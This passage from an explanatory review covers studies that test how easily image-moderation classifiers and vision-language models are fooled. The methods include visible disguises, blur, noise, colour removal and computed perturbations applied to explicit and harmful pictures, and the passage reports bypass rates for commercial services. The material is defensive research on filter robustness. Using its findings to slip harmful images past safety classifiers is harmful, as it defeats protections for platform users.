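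The researchers chose the strength of each disguise by searching for the settings that most impaired one large network's performance. They then looked at 50 examples and changed the settings if more than two had become unrecognisable. A drawback is that this tuning may make the disguises unusually hard for networks of the same design.

The researchers reserved three disguises for testing. They counted a photograph as recognised only if the network identified it under all three, which imitates an uploader who tries one disguise after another. They tested 33 pretrained networks according to the abstract, or 38 according to the paper's list of contributions. Larger networks did better than smaller ones in the same family, and training on more photographs also helped. A vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate, had the best overall result on the three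 reserved disguises. But the largest ConvNext, another recent design, beat the largest transformer on 8 of the 22 disguises, in one case by almost nine percentage points.

CLIP, which many safety classifiers use, did slightly worse on two of the reserved disguises than a comparable network trained on ImageNet, and better on the third. The researchers suggest that the third disguise looks more natural, so CLIP's training images may have included something like it.

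### Whether training on known disguises protects against new ones

Stimberg and colleagues next trained networks on the other 19 disguises, with ordinary photographs as half of the training pictures. Even small networks learned to recognize pictures altered with the disguises they had trained on, but they improved much less on the three reserved disguises. A large ResNet trained on all 19 did clearly worse on those three than the best pretrained networks, which had not been trained on any of the disguises.

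The researchers also added the disguises to the training one at a time. Accuracy on the reserved disguises rose sharply when they added a closely related one, but otherwise barely changed. For instance, one reserved disguise combined a change of perspective with a second photograph, and training on either part alone helped slightly. Four methods designed for distribution shift gave no significant improvement over ordinary training. Geirhos and colleagues had similarly found that networks trained on one kind of noise failed on another.

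General-purpose augmentation was more useful. The researchers compared seven methods, and MixUp worked best. It blends two training photographs and trains the network to predict both labels in proportion to the blend. Only MixUp and a similar method, CutMix, raised accuracy on all three reserved disguises.

Adversarial training with small computed perturbations lowered accuracy on the disguises. A provider that hardens its classifier against invisible changes could therefore make it easier to fool with visible ones, which spammers are more likely to use. Training on known disguises didn't have this drawback, and it slightly raised accuracy on clean photographs. It is worth doing, but a provider shouldn't expect it to stop new disguises.

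The benchmark is also an easier test than a determined uploader would pose. None of its disguises are adjusted based on a classifier's output, and it includes only three attempts per picture.

### Five detectors and fifty pictures

Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, tested commercial detectors directly, though mostly with computed perturbations. They sent 50 sexually explicit pictures to services from Clarifai, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and to Yahoo's free model. The five detectors flagged 80 to 96 percent of the unaltered pictures, an average of 88 percent, although the paper's text gives a figure above 90.

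The researchers then used a free ResNet-18 to compute perturbations and sent the altered pictures to the detectors. The average detection rate fell to between 44 and 68 percent, depending on the method, and individual results ranged from 4 to 94 percent. Four of the researchers examined the altered pictures and agreed that every one was still recognisably explicit.

These figures partly reflect strict thresholds. For the three detectors that return scores, the researchers counted a picture as detected only if it scored above 0.8 or 0.9, so a site with a lower cut-off might have blocked some of the pictures they counted as missed.

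One method added a blur on top of the perturbation. Two of the detectors flagged about 25 percentage points more pictures with the blur than with the perturbation alone, probably because the blur erased part of the perturbation. Another flagged 18 points fewer. Li and colleagues had found the same inconsistency when they used blurring as a defence in 2019. A related study from the same university, *Exploring the Vulnerability of the State-of-the-Art Content Moderation Image Classifiers*, says that its author reported the weaknesses to the affected platforms.

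### Three services in 2026

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues published the largest test so far of simple edits on moderation services, with about 600,000 queries to OpenAI, Amazon and Google. Three of the seven edits they used are fixed: removing the colour, inverting the colours, and swapping the red, green and blue channels. The other four, two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, have adjustable strength.

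To compare providers, the researchers drew 1,000 pictures at random from a large pornography collection. They sent the unaltered pictures to each service and kept only those it flagged, which left 912 to 985 per service. An edit succeeded if the service classified the edited picture as safe.

To limit the damage from adjustable edits, the researchers required a minimum similarity between the altered picture and the original. They measured similarity with MS-SSIM, which repeats the SSIM comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the two pictures and combines the results. From the versions they had made of each edit, they used the strongest one that stayed above the minimum for each picture. Fixed edits had no minimum because they come in only one strength.

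The three fixed edits were each tried on three services. Eight of the nine tests got less than 9 percent of flagged pictures through, with a low of 0.8 percent, and the ninth was an outlier at 44 percent. Adjustable edits were more effective. With the similarity floor at 0.6, one of them got 30 to 46 percent past the three services. A score of 0.6 allows plainly visible damage. The researchers describe the content as still recognisable but report no test with viewers.

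In another respect the rates are too low, because the researchers counted each edit separately and an uploader can try several.

Alecci and colleagues also tested OpenAI's service without any floor. Depending on the edit, 86 to 100 percent of flagged pictures then passed at some strength. Like the 100 percent rates from 2019, these figures mainly reflect how much the researchers were willing to damage the pictures. They emphasise that many pictures passed at low or moderate strength, but they measured strength as a share of their own maximum, so "low" depends on where they set that maximum.

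### Differences between kinds of content

Only OpenAI's service was free, so the researchers compared kinds of content on that service alone. They added Hateful Memes, a set of 11,605 pictures with text on them, and the sexual, violent and self-harm pictures from UnsafeBench.

| Collection | Pictures flagged before editing | Share of flagged pictures passed after a fixed edit |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 912 of 1,000 | 1–8% |
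| UnsafeBench (three categories) | 704 of 3,010 | 16–35% |
| Hateful Memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 14–21% |

Within UnsafeBench, edits worked best on self-harm pictures, then sexual ones, and at most of the similarity floors they worked least well on violent ones. The paper doesn't say how many of the 704 flagged pictures belonged to each category, so this order is uncertain.

The higher rates outside pornography may be partly due to false alarms. Alecci and colleagues ignored the collections' own labels and used the service's first result for each picture as the baseline. If the service wrongly flagged a harmless picture and then passed it after an edit, they counted the edit as a successful attack. This would rarely happen with a collection of pornography, but both of the other collections contain many harmless pictures. Flagged pictures in those collections may also have scored closer to the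 threshold before editing.

The meme result is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's service doesn't check images for hate. The researchers left hateful pictures out of the UnsafeBench test for that reason, yet they sent the service the memes as images too. It presumably flagged those 1,337 memes for sexual, violent or self-harm content, so the result is weak evidence about hate that depends on combining words with a picture.

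UnsafeBench also includes generated pictures, but Alecci and colleagues don't report results for them separately. They edited finished pictures in every collection, as someone uploading to a platform could, so their rates don't apply to a safety checker that screens a generator's output before the user can edit it.

### What the researchers recommend

Alecci and colleagues conclude that a platform should never rely on a moderation service alone. They recommend that platforms combine several signals, regularly retest their filters with realistic edits, and send uncertain cases to another check or a human reviewer. They also point out that an uploader can apply an edit with free software, while the platform has to pay for every extra check.

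The results support the advice not to rely on a single service, but they don't show how much a second one would help. The researchers had verdicts from all three services on the same 1,000 pornographic pictures, but they don't report how many edited pictures got past all three. That number could be large, since in 2018 more than a third of the disguised advertisements on Chinese social media got past four detectors at once.

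### Loss of colour in 2019 and 2026

Removing an image's colour is the easiest edit to compare over time because it has no adjustable strength. Li and colleagues tried it on Google's and Amazon's pornography detectors in 2019. The percentages below are as published, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Service | Passed in 2019 | Passed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4% (4 of 90) | 1.1% (11 of 985) |
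| Amazon | 11% (9 of 84) | 1.8% (17 of 962) |

Both rates fell. Amazon's drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 2019 sample is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 19 percent and the 2026 sample with about 1 to 3 percent. The evidence of a real drop is weaker for Google, because its 2019 rate is based on four pictures and the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 1 percent.

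Even a real difference between the rates wouldn't prove that the models improved, since the two tests used different pictures. Li and colleagues had shrunk their hand-picked pictures, which removes detail that a classifier might need once the colour is gone. Alecci and colleagues took theirs from an existing collection and don't mention shrinking them. Their pictures may also have been more blatant, and so harder to get past a filter. Google flagged 98.5 percent of them before any edit, compared with 90 percent of Li and colleagues' pictures in 2019.

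The rules for success also differed. In 2026, an edited picture got past Amazon only if the service returned no moderation label at all. Amazon had added many labels since 2019, so an edited picture had more chances of keeping at least one. That alone could lower the bypass rate, even if the model had not become better at recognising nudity. For Google, the 2026 rule was easier to meet in one respect, because a fall from LIKELY to POSSIBLE was enough, whereas Li and colleagues required the prediction to change completely.

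The two services may well have improved, but this edit never worked very well on pornography. In 2019 it already failed on every flagged pornographic picture at Baidu and Alibaba. A firmer comparison would require sending Li and colleagues' original pictures to the current services and judging the results by the 2019 rules.

### Whether large multimodal models are sturdier

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because their training data contains so much of it. The study then focuses on the kinds that affect them more, including noise and blur, the same edits that had defeated the older services.

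In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 49 kinds of edit on 11 open models, most of the edits at three strengths. The models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures rather than moderating them. On the more visual of two question sets, 64 to 91 percent of the mild edits, depending on the model, lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. A few edits did far more damage, lowering accuracy by 26 to 34 points in each model's worst case.

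Those losses are larger than they sound because the models could answer 38 to 45 percent of the questions correctly without seeing any picture, by guessing or from the wording. The worst edit therefore removed between 55 and 76 percent of the accuracy each model gained from seeing the picture. A moderation model that receives only a picture has no question wording to help it.

How bad an edit looked was a poor guide to how much it lowered the models' scores. Severe darkening lowered them by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur that shuffles neighbouring pixels lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down had a larger effect than 39 of the 42 adjustable edits at full strength. In tests such as Alecci and colleagues', two edits with the same similarity score may therefore not be equally hard for a model.

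Saxena and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and its robustness, although larger networks had done better on Stimberg and colleagues' disguised images. Both results may hold, because much of the extra size in a model that combines vision and language can go into the language part, which doesn't help if the vision part has already lost the content.

Evidence from moderation itself is mixed. In the UnsafeBench tests, classifiers built on vision-language models resisted computed perturbations better than conventional classifiers did, but were no better against random noise. Vision-language models also have trouble with harmful text that people can read but models overlook. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3-VL failed to flag most pictures containing such text. Qu and colleagues had found the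 same with older models and hidden hate messages.

Of the three services Alecci and colleagues tested, only OpenAI's is publicly known to run on a large multimodal model. It was never the most robust against any of the fixed edits, and it was about as robust as Google's at the similarity floor of 0.6. Amazon and Google disclose too little about their models for anyone to tell whether the test compared old and new designs or only new ones.
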